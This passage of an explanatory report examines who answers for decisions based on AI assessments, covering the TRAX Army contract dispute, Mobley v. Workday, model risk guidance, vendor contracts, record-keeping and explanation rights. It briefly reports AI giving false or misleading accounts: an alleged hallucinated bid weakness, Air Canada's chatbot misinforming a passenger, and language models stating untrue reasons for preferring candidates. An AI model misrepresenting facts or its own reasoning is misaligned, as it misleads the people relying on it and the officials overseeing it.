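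A separate problem is that companies cannot use the GDPR to correct errors in the underlying data. In a case settled in 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Dun & Bradstreet, a large supplier of business credit reports, of misleading firms that bought a product meant to improve their scores. The commission also said that firms had struggled to get errors in their reports corrected. The settlement provided refunds for some customers and required the company to handle disputed information better. Many firms use Dun & Bradstreet's reports to decide whom to trade with, so a supplier may lose customers over an uncorrected error without those customers ever mentioning the report.

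Private evidence is even weaker on whether scores lead to better purchasing. Neither the survey of buyers in Procurement Magazine nor the comparison of ESG ratings by Berg and colleagues shows how many disruptions scores prevented or how many sound suppliers lost work because of them. Measuring these effects would require comparing similar suppliers, some assessed with scores and some without.

### The White Sands contract

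In May 2025, the US Army invited bids to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and received three. A panel called the source selection evaluation board assessed them, and an official called the source selection authority then chose the winner. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is a congressional watchdog that hears complaints from losing bidders. Its *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) sets out how the Army rated the two bidders in the later dispute.

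| | TRAX | Southwest Range Services |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (one significant strength, two strengths) | Outstanding (two significant strengths, four strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (two strengths, one weakness) | Outstanding (three significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
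| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The first two rows made up the technical factor, on which both bidders were rated outstanding overall. TRAX was about $29.4 million cheaper, so an official who looked only at the ratings could easily have chosen it. The official in this case compared the findings behind the ratings and concluded that Southwest Range's proposal was worth the extra money. GAO has long encouraged this approach by treating ratings as guides to judgement. When officials compare findings in this way, a false one can affect their decision even if it does not change a rating.

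One finding was false. The evaluators had given TRAX a weakness for planning to reorganise the existing workforce by mirroring the range's own structure. TRAX replied that its proposal referred to "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake, but called this a "harmless error".

GAO agreed and denied the protest on 14 May 2026. It upholds a protest only if the bidder would have had a substantial chance of winning without the error. The official had listed the weakness when comparing the bids, but his reasons for preferring Southwest Range concerned that company's strengths. Continuity of operations also counted for much less than management and staffing. GAO did not discuss whether the weakness had lowered TRAX's rating for continuity from outstanding to good. Even without the weakness, TRAX would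 have had two ordinary strengths in continuity against three significant ones.

GAO's decision does not mention AI. TRAX made AI central to its case when it took the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims, a trial court that hears claims against the federal government. Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (2026) dates the complaint to late July and reports TRAX's allegation that AI had hallucinated (presented false statements as fact) several times, making TRAX's bid look weaker than its rival's.

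In its complaint, TRAX called the false weakness "a classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the board had checked, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026). The Army said that the official who chose the winner had not used AI to evaluate the bids. TRAX replied that this did not settle the matter, because the official had adopted the board's findings and the Army "refused to say" whether the board had used AI.

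These were all allegations. A language model might well make a false reference to a bidder's proposal, but so can a tired evaluator, for instance by copying a comment from the wrong file. To tell which had happened, the court needed to see what the AI had written about TRAX.

### What the court found

The court's ruling, reissued publicly on 22 September, established that an Army analyst had run the three bids through an AI platform called FAST TRACK while the competition was still in progress. The analyst's task was to test whether the Army could use the platform in future competitions.

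As National Law Review recounts, the government first told the court that the board had seen only one of the three AI reports and had found it "not useable". Later declarations showed that the reports on TRAX and Southwest Range had gone to the contracting officer and two members of the board. The government said the analyst had produced the reports after the board finished its evaluations. The court thought this unlikely, because parts of the board's evaluation of the third bidder were nearly identical, sentence for sentence, to the AI report on that bidder.

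The court ordered the government to add the reports to the administrative record, the documents a judge uses to review an agency's decision. The reports belonged there because they concerned the actual bids, they dated from the decision-making process, and the people involved in the decision had received them. It did not matter whether the board had found them useful.

The court still ruled against TRAX, holding that "more is needed" to prove improper reliance, as quoted in National Law Review. The board's evaluations of TRAX and Southwest Range overlapped very little with the AI reports on them, and TRAX could not show that any error in the findings it challenged came from AI. The court also declined to treat AI's possible contribution to the board's findings as a reason to give them less deference.

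| Claim | What the Army, GAO or the court said |
|---|---|
| The Army gave TRAX a weakness that it did not deserve | The Army conceded this |
| The weakness cost TRAX a substantial chance of winning | GAO rejected this |
| Officials received AI reports on the bids during the competition | The court found this |
| The board's evaluation of the third bidder closely matched AI text | The court found this |
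| AI invented TRAX's weakness | TRAX alleged this but did not prove it |
| Reliance on AI made the award unlawful | The court found this unproven |

The clearest sign of copying was in the evaluation of a bidder that had not brought the case. The AI reports came to light only because TRAX suspected an error in its own evaluation, so that bidder had no obvious way of knowing that its evaluation resembled one of them.

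After the ruling, on 5 October, the court issued a separate order seeking more information about the government's declarations, according to National Law Review. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the same court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions over factual misrepresentations about the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. That order very probably arose from the TRAX case, given how the government's account had changed. It does not itself impose a penalty, and the attorneys may have passed on what the Army told them.

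The government can face sanctions over an incomplete record even if the award survives. In an earlier dispute over an Army contract, the Court of Federal Claims blocked the award at Oak Grove Technologies' request and sanctioned the government for repeatedly leaving material evidence out of the record. On appeal, the Federal Circuit (2024) set aside the judgment and the injunction but upheld the sanctions.

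### Considering a report and relying on it

The TRAX ruling distinguishes between officials considering an AI report, relying on it, and making an error that mattered because of it. The court found that officials had considered an AI report for all three bids. The near-identical passages strongly suggest that they also relied on it when evaluating the third bidder. But TRAX could not show such reliance in the findings that decided its own case, so it never established that the report had caused an error that mattered.

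"Considered" has a wider meaning here than on the scale of reliance used for employment decisions. On that scale, a manager considers a rating if she gives it some weight. In the TRAX case, officials considered a report by receiving and looking at it, even if they then decided it was worthless. The wider meaning suits decisions about what a judge should see, because people are poor at identifying what influenced them, as the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggested.

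Comparing texts, as the court did, is useful for detecting reliance but incomplete. An evaluator can reword a conclusion from an AI report, which leaves little overlap. Two texts may also share phrases because both quote the same bid. Matching whole sentences are much stronger evidence of reliance, but they do not show whether the evaluator checked them. She might have compared each one with the proposal, agreed and seen no reason to rewrite it.

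TRAX argued that courts defer to "agency judgments and discretion, not algorithms". The argument has some force. Judges defer to evaluators because evaluators have expertise and have read the bids, and neither reason applies to a paragraph that an evaluator pasted in without reading. But if courts deferred less whenever AI might have been involved, a losing bidder could weaken an accurate finding by showing that someone on the panel had opened a chatbot. The TRAX ruling gives little guidance on the harder case, where the evaluation of a bidder's own bid matches an AI report and contains a serious mistake.

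The court made the government disclose the reports, but TRAX still had to connect them to an error. Before the ruling, the lawyer Ira Rushing had told Federal News Network that agencies would now "have to prove a human meaningfully reviewed" whatever AI had produced, but the court did not require that. A losing bidder therefore has a heavier burden of proof than an employee under California's No Robo Bosses Act, and can hardly meet it without documents the agency holds. Another judge on that court could rule differently, because the judges are not bound by each other's rulings.

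### Federal rules on AI in bid evaluation

No specific federal acquisition rule governs how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, Federal News Network reported in August. Several general rules still apply, including the Federal Acquisition Regulation's requirement that the source selection authority exercise "independent judgment" and document the decision. That official may use reports prepared by others, so adopting the evaluation board's findings is not in itself improper. The requirement gives less protection when the board's findings come from AI, because the official can judge independently between two bids while relying on false descriptions of them.

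National Law Review's *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (2026) describes other grounds on which a bidder might object. An AI tool may judge bids on criteria that weren't in the solicitation, omit an important detail from its summary, or make competing proposals look more alike than they are. The last fault would be especially serious in a contest like the one at White Sands, where both bids had nearly the same ratings and the choice depended on the details behind them. The article is mainly about shadow AI, meaning tools that evaluators use without official approval. An agency can't add a chatbot's report to the record if it doesn't know that an evaluator requested one.

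An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office requires safeguards such as testing and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. The term covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as rights, safety or access to important services. Whether a company's chance of winning a contract is such a matter is debatable. Defense One reports that the Defense Department is increasingly using AI in "high-impact" bid evaluations. Even if the memorandum covered these evaluations, an agency could say, as the Army did, that its tool was only a test and not a basis for the decision.

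The lawyer Alan Chvotkin hopes agencies will start disclosing in the solicitation whether and where they will use AI. He told Federal News Network that it matters to bidders whether an agency uses AI to check compliance or to evaluate proposals. A compliance check might confirm that a bid contains the required forms, which anyone can verify, while an evaluation judges how good the bid is. Disclosure would also give bidders a reason to ask for the AI reports when the agency explains its decision, before the protest deadline.

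Disclosure would not have exposed the White Sands reports if the Army had regarded them as a test rather than part of the evaluation. An agency can avoid this problem by testing a tool on bids from a competition that has already ended. It can then compare the tool's findings with the board's without showing them to anyone who is choosing a winner.

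## Who answers for a decision based on an AI assessment

If a bidder had lost the White Sands contract because of a false finding, it would have been hard to say whether the analyst, the evaluation board or the official who chose the winner was accountable, partly because "accountable" has several meanings.

### Explanation, fault and cost

Someone can be accountable for a decision by having to explain it, by being at fault for it, or by bearing the losses it causes. Whoever has to explain it must tell the affected person, or a court, how the organisation reached the decision. A person is at fault if they could and should have acted differently. The losses include compensation, fines and whatever the affected person loses.

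The person at fault for a decision may not be the one who pays for it. Under the main federal laws on race, sex and age discrimination, courts in California and neighbouring states do not hold individual supervisors liable. If a manager rejects someone because of her age, the manager is at fault but the employer pays. In the Horizon scandal, public money has funded compensation while the inquiry is still working out who was at fault.

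An organisation cannot shift accountability to its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

### Tracing one wrongful dismissal

Suppose a company dismisses a customer service agent after its software counted the agent's medical leave as low output. The vendor had warned in its manual that the software treats days without calls as idle time unless the company connects its leave records. The tool owner, who heads workforce analysis, read the warning and asked for €8,000 to connect them. The operations director refused, then told managers to dismiss anyone rated below two. The agent's manager had taken over the team after the agent's return and did not know about the leave.

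| Party | What it controlled | What it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whether to sign the dismissal or ask questions first | The rating, but not the leave |
| Personnel department | The leave records and the last check before dismissal | The agent's leave, and two similar errors that it had corrected by hand |
| Tool owner | The software's settings and data connections | That the software could count leave as idle time |
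| Senior management | The budget and the rule on low ratings | That the tool owner had asked for money to fix a fault |
| Vendor | How the software treated missing data by default | That the default could misjudge people on leave, but not that this customer had kept it |

The manager has to explain the dismissal to the agent, but the only explanation she can give is wrong. The director is probably most at fault, because he knew about the defect and still made the rating decisive. The personnel department could have stopped the dismissal, and should have told the tool owner about the earlier errors. The vendor gave a warning, but it could also have made the software show "no data" instead of zero. The manager could have asked the agent about the gap. Any of these steps might have prevented the dismissal, so each party bears some of the fault.

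The company will probably pay the compensation. Until then, the agent goes without her wages, and her reputation may never recover.

### Moral crumple zones

The manager is the easiest of the five to blame, because she signed the letter. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human nearest to an automated system protects the system's reputation by taking the blame for a failure she had little control over.

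One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping, but a light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the public blame fell on them instead of on the designers of the controls. A rating of "poor" can mislead a manager in the same way if it shows only that the software recorded few calls.

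The person closest to an automated system is sometimes at fault as well. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them from growing complacent. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, which settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was the only one to face criminal punishment, although Uber had also contributed to the accident.

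Many employers' AI policies make managers fully responsible for whatever they sign. That is fair if the manager had the records, time and authority to find the error in the AI assessment. Otherwise, she takes the blame for an error she could not have found.

### Whether naming someone improves care

Employers can reply that someone has to be responsible, and that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. The flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues partly supports the second claim.

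*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the wider research and found that the effect depends on the kind of accountability. People were most likely to think self-critically if they learnt, before forming an opinion, that they would have to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. It also helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how people reached their decisions. People tended to agree with the audience if they knew what it wanted, and to defend their choice if they had already committed to one. So if a manager knows that her director wants low-rated staff gone, having to answer to that director probably makes her less careful.

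Since 2016, British banks have had to name a senior manager for each main area of their business, and regulators can fine a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers to a new IT system, and many of them had trouble using their accounts. The regulator later fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not ensuring that TSB managed its IT supplier properly, including checking that the supplier was ready. Abarca was a much fairer person to punish than a branch employee because he had real control over the supplier, but naming him in advance had not prevented the failure.

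Whom to name depends partly on who can prevent the error most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed for accident law. In the example, connecting the leave records costs €8,000 once. If managers spent 15 minutes checking the leave behind each of 1,000 ratings a year, the 250 hours would cost €12,500 a year at €50 an hour, and they would still miss some errors. The tool owner should answer for this kind of error if she has the budget to fix it. The manager should answer for what only she can see, such as an agent's calls running long because he was training a new colleague.

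### Mobley v. Workday

The vendor in the example might also have to answer to the people its software assesses. In the leading American case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the personnel software company Workday in 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He alleges that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing for that employer as a contractor.

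Mobley claimed that Workday had intentionally discriminated on the basis of race and age, and that its tools had a disparate impact based on race, age and disability. A practice has a disparate impact if it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Federal employment discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She found it plausible that Workday's customers had done so. According to Mobley's complaint, Workday's website advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin saw no legal difference between delegating the work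 to software and to a person.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor that sells employers a tool it knows screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling them. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination, because they did not know about it. If the vendor were not liable as their agent, apparently nobody would be. But Lin also limited the theory that a vendor can be an employer's agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

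Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it screened applicants but did not find them. A judge at this stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. Lin therefore did not decide whether Workday's software had rejected Mobley or discriminated against anyone.

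In May 2025 Judge Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*, 2025). Rejected applicants aged 40 and over could then receive notice of the case and choose to join. The bar for this step is low, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), because the court examines the evidence more closely if the defendant later asks it to break up the group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Lin thought common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantaged applicants over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

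The case grew in 2026, when an amended complaint alleged that Workday's tools used data such as career breaks and medical leave, much like the software in the dismissal example (HR Dive, 2026). In June, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to proceed (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). The plaintiffs did not ask for approval of a class action until September (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*), although ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* presented the June ruling as that approval.

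| Date | What Lin decided | What she left open |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Applicants can sue Workday as its customers' agent | Whether it was their agent in fact, and whether its tools discriminated |
| May 2025 | Applicants aged 40 and over can join the age claim | Whether their cases are similar enough to stay together |
| June 2026 | Claims under California law can proceed | Whether Workday broke that law |
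| July 2026 | Workday cannot appeal immediately on whether federal age law lets job applicants claim disparate impact | How an appeal court would answer that question |

By November 2026, more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to remove them and to refuse the class action, which could cover millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions. Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of those who joined. It adds that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that did not. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027.

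The comparison between employers is weak evidence either way, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. Stronger evidence would be that the tools put forward, say, 30% of younger applicants and only 21% of equally qualified older ones. Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data available to him did not include it. Workday's point that evidence of scoring is missing matters more, since someone the software never assessed has no claim against the company. But applicants can hardly supply that evidence themselves. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* cites experts who think there have been few such lawsuits because many applicants don't know that employers use AI.

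If Workday wins in March, the agent theory would survive, but applicants would have to sue separately, which the plaintiffs say they could not realistically afford. The theory would not excuse employers. Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to a third party.

### Owners, builders and checkers

Banks began dividing responsibility for their models before most employers did. American regulators issued detailed guidance on this in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation later adopted it as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the guidance, each model had an owner with "ultimate accountability for model use and performance". Separate control staff could restrict the model's use, and internal auditors checked whether the owner and control staff were doing their jobs.

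The guidance relied on "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective, informed people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. Users alone are poor critics because they seldom question a result that benefits them. For instance, a purchasing department with a savings target has little reason to doubt a passing score for the cheapest supplier.

In April 2026, regulators replaced this text with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It keeps effective challenge, under which critics should have expertise, enough independence and the standing to bring about changes. But it no longer describes a model owner's duties, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can carry out tasks on their own), so it would not cover a language model's summary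 of a supplier's accounts.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled that gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) lists clear accountability and human approval of consequential decisions among the things banks should consider, but the framework imposes no new requirements. The 2011 text may still be the most useful model for employers because it assigns responsibilities most clearly.

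In the dismissal example, the head of workforce analysis would still be the software's named owner, the vendor would be its builder, and the managers would be its users. The checker would come from another department, compare a sample of ratings with the leave records, and have the power to suspend the rule on dismissals until someone fixed the fault. A small firm without a suitable department could hire an outsider.

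A separate checker can still fail. In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase began using a new model, built by someone in the unit, to estimate its possible trading losses. The bank's model reviewers were independent of the unit, but they approved the model despite its weaknesses after the unit pressed them to hurry. The bank's task force reported in 2013 that a spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the model's estimate of volatility. This error was one of several causes of the unit's loss of about $6 billion in 2012.

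### What a vendor contract can and cannot shift

An employer that buys assessment software can check it properly only if the contract allows this. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a vendor should supply test results and state where its product works badly, and the bank should compare the product's output with the bank's own outcomes. An employer could ask its vendor for the same information, including test results for different groups of applicants. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports advice from the law firm Polsinelli that banks should also seek audit rights, notice of important changes, help with investigations and terms on liability for errors. Without notice of changes, an employer would not know when to repeat its tests.

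The employer also needs data about individual cases. A useful clause would require the vendor to provide, within five working days, the input data, software version and output for any assessment the employer names. Without such a clause, the employer may owe the dismissed agent an explanation that only the vendor can give.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover certain losses of another. Suppose the vendor promises to cover legal claims arising from faults in its software, up to one year's fees (€60,000). If several wrongly dismissed employees win €400,000 in total, the employer still pays €340,000. If the indemnity excluded losses caused by the employer's settings, the employer would pay the full €400,000, because it had chosen not to connect its leave records.

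Even a generous indemnity only reimburses the employer. The dismissed employee did not sign the contract, so the contract does not remove her claim against the employer. The GDPR applies the same principle to harm from unlawful data processing. A person can recover her full loss from any organisation responsible for it, which can then claim back the others' shares.

In the United States, an employer may be unable to pass the cost of discrimination on to a vendor. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court stopped a property developer from recovering all its losses from its architect after disability groups had sued over inaccessible flats. The court reasoned that a developer that could pass on the whole cost would have less reason to obey the law. However, the federal appeals court that covers California let Los Angeles seek such losses from a contractor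 in *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services* (2017). Neither case was about employment or software, so an employer cannot be sure that a court would enforce a vendor's promise to pay for discrimination.

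## Records, reasons and the right to challenge

To decide whether an employer or its vendor should pay for a wrongful dismissal, a court needs evidence of how the dismissal came about. The best evidence is usually a record made at the time, because managers change jobs, vendors update their software and people misremember their reasons.

### What a record must contain

A good record lets a reader who was not there reconstruct the decision. It should preserve the output exactly as the manager saw it, because a language model may word its summary differently the next time. It should also identify the version of the tool, including any instructions and thresholds, and keep the source data as they stood that day. Otherwise, if someone later corrects a leave record, a rating based on the earlier version will make no sense.

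The rest of the record covers what people did: what the reviewer checked and found, why the organisation decided as it did, and whether anyone disagreed. Disagreement is worth recording even when it didn't change the decision, because it shows which objections the manager had heard.

Suppose a food company tries out a carton maker for three months and then refuses it a contract. The purchasing manager's record might look like this:

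| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No contract for the carton maker. Purchasing manager, 12 May |
| Output as seen | Risk score 74 out of 100, status "high". The summary cites late deliveries, little cash and a pending lawsuit. Screenshot attached |
| Tool and settings | Version 4.2. The risk department set "high" at 70 in January |
| Source data | Accounts for 2024, 31 trial deliveries, one news report. Copies attached |
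| Checks | Warehouse receipts: 9 of 31 deliveries late. Accounts for 2025: enough cash. Court register: the lawsuit concerns another firm with a similar name |
| Reasons | 71% of deliveries came on time, and the trial terms required 95%. The lawsuit and the cash position played no part |
| Disagreement | The production manager would have used the supplier for non-urgent orders. The company expects none this year |
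| Follow-up | Sent the supplier the list of late deliveries, with two weeks to correct it. Told the vendor about the lawsuit error |

A later reader can see that two of the tool's three criticisms were wrong or out of date, and that the refusal did not depend on them. The supplier can compare the nine dates with its own delivery notes. If it proves that eight of those deliveries were on time, its rate rises to 97% and the reason for refusing it no longer applies.

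Many records contain only "Reviewed and approved, 12 May". The entry would read the same if the manager had opened no documents, or had refused the supplier because of another firm's lawsuit. It gives the supplier no reasons to dispute, and it would not help a company prove that its review was more than symbolic, which Uber failed to do in Amsterdam.

### Three kinds of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of an AI-assisted decision may want to know how the tool works in general, why it produced this result, or why the organisation acted on it.

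| Explanation | In the carton maker's case | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Of the model | The tool combines accounts, deliveries and news. Its vendor tested it on large manufacturers | The tool does not suit small firms |
| Of the score | The lawsuit added 16 points. Without it, the score would have been 58 | The tool used another firm's lawsuit |
| Of the decision | Too many deliveries were late under the trial terms | The buyer misread the terms |

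An organisation can give one kind of explanation and omit the one that matters. A vendor's account of its method does not explain why a customer service agent received one out of five. An explanation of her score would show that the software counted her leave as low output, but not why her employer dismisses everyone rated below two.

A language model's explanation of its own score should be treated with particular caution, because Castleman and colleagues found that models sometimes gave untrue reasons for preferring a candidate. A more reliable way to find out what affected the score is to change one fact, for example by removing the lawsuit, and run the tool again several times.

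### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) decided what a person can demand after being scored automatically. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because, according to an automated credit assessment, she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment used to refuse her.

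The Court held that the GDPR gives a person in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and she must be able to tell which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the company might say that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

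That example explains the score, but she also needs to know whether the company has her address right. The CJEU treated access to the data as a separate right. An employer or credit agency should therefore be ready to supply both the data and an explanation of how it used them.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. That may be less than the full method, but a country cannot pass a law that generally puts trade secrets ahead of the person's access, as Austria's did.

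These rights apply to automated decisions under Article 22, which since the SCHUFA judgment can include a score that another party relies on heavily. They are also slow to enforce. An Austrian court ruled for the woman in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still trying to obtain her explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies even when a person took a real part in the decision. If an employer bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations". These must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. Describing only the software would not be enough, because the main elements include the employer's own reasons.

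The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly covers human decisions, which Article 22 does not. It sets out no procedure for handling trade secrets. Courts may well borrow the procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case, although the CJEU was interpreting a different law there.

It is also uncertain when employees can start to use Article 86, because it appears to fall outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed to December 2027 but depends on that chapter's rules for classifying tools as high-risk. Even once it applies, the article will probably do little for companies that lose business because of a supplier score, since the employment category does not cover such scores.

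### The Houston teachers

American law has no general equivalent, but public employees can sometimes rely on the Constitution. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court in Texas considered scores that estimated how much each teacher had raised pupils' test results above what the pupils' earlier results predicted. Courthouse News reports that the district had set a goal of dismissing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

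The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret from the teachers and the district. The teachers knew their scores but could not check them, and the district conceded that nobody could verify them independently. Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district had warned that changing one teacher's data would mean repeating the analysis for the whole district, at considerable cost, and could alter other teachers' scores.

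Judge Stephen Smith rejected the argument that the scores were too inaccurate to be a rational basis for decisions, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. But he allowed the teachers' procedural claim to go to trial. A teacher facing dismissal was entitled to enough information to show any error behind the decision, and could not get it if the calculation was secret. Smith reasoned that if a secret method is incompatible with a fair procedure, the employer should stop using it for dismissals. The vendor, SAS, would not have to publish its software.

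The case settled before trial, so no court made a final ruling on whether the district had acted unlawfully. According to AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on these scores as long as they could not independently test or challenge them. The constitutional right to a fair procedure does not bind private employers, but they can voluntarily take the same approach by refusing to buy a score for disciplinary use if nobody outside the vendor can check it.

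### The Eightfold lawsuit

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 may give job applicants a right to see and correct their scores. The law covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. Before rejecting an applicant because of such a report, an employer must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She can then dispute errors with the company that compiled the report.

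In January 2026, two rejected applicants sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), they allege that Eightfold secretly scored each applicant's likelihood of success from 0 to 5, and that employers often discarded low scorers before anyone read their applications. They argue that these scores are consumer reports. They also claim that Eightfold took data from social media and gave them no chance to correct mistakes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026).

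Eightfold denies this. A spokesman quoted in Jacobs's *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* said the company uses only information from candidates and employers. Its legal argument is that it sells software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). The source of the data could matter a great deal. A tool that only reorganises an applicant's own CV looks more like an employer's filing system, but adding facts from elsewhere makes it look more like a credit agency. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance that would have favoured the applicants, but later withdrew it.

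The applicants filed in a California state court, and the case is now in federal court (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). As of early October 2026, the court had not ruled on Eightfold's request to dismiss the case. The two sides finished their written arguments on 9 July, and the court cancelled a hearing planned for August (Mondaq, *Your Adverse-Action Workflow Starts Too Late*).

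A ruling for the applicants would affect employers outside the case. Mondaq notes that the duties to give notice and a copy fall on the employer, so a vendor's promise to cover legal costs would not fulfil them. The act sets damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, or $1 million to $10 million for 10,000 applicants. Federal courts require proof of concrete harm. California's appeal courts disagree about whether applicants must prove it in state court, as Mondaq's *California Courts Of Appeal Split On Standing Requirement* explains.

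Even then, a right to correct data would help some applicants more than others. A candidate whose file contains someone else's criminal conviction can prove the mistake, but one who received two out of five for "likelihood of success" from accurate data would find it much harder to prove the score wrong. An employer that rejects her never sees how she would have performed.

### How long to keep records

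California's civil rights regulations, which have applied since 1 October 2025, require employers to keep personnel and application records for four years, up from two. The records include an automated decision system's inputs and outputs, and data used to customise the system for that employer. The four years run from the date of the record or of the employer's decision, whichever is later. If a person files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

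The employer that ranked 400 applicants and read 20 files must therefore keep the ranking and the data behind it for all 400. If its vendor deleted the scores after a year, the employer would be in breach, so the contract has to cover retention as well as access. Employees and applicants generally have three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, and with a shorter retention period the evidence could be deleted before they complain.

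In the EU, the AI Act will require employers that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, but the GDPR forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. A company with staff in California and Germany therefore cannot assume that keeping records for four years is right in both places.

### When the record does not support the evaluation

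A decision can fail for lack of evidence even when no AI is involved. In GAO's *Amentum Technology Inc.; SOS International LLC* (2026), two losing bidders, Amentum and SOS International (SOSi), challenged the award of a Defense Intelligence Agency contract for intelligence analysts. The agency had asked bidders to answer its questions in oral presentations, which it recorded. Under its rules, the bidder with the best technical evaluation would win if its price was fair. The agency chose General Dynamics Information Technology at about $815 million over SOSi at $807 million and Amentum at $790 million.

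The evaluators recorded four points in SOSi's favour and one against it. They said SOSi had answered a question about video systems by citing a network that the military stopped using more than eight years earlier. GAO listened to the recording and found no mention of the network in that answer. SOSi had referred to it once in reply to another question, but the agency did not rely on that passage.

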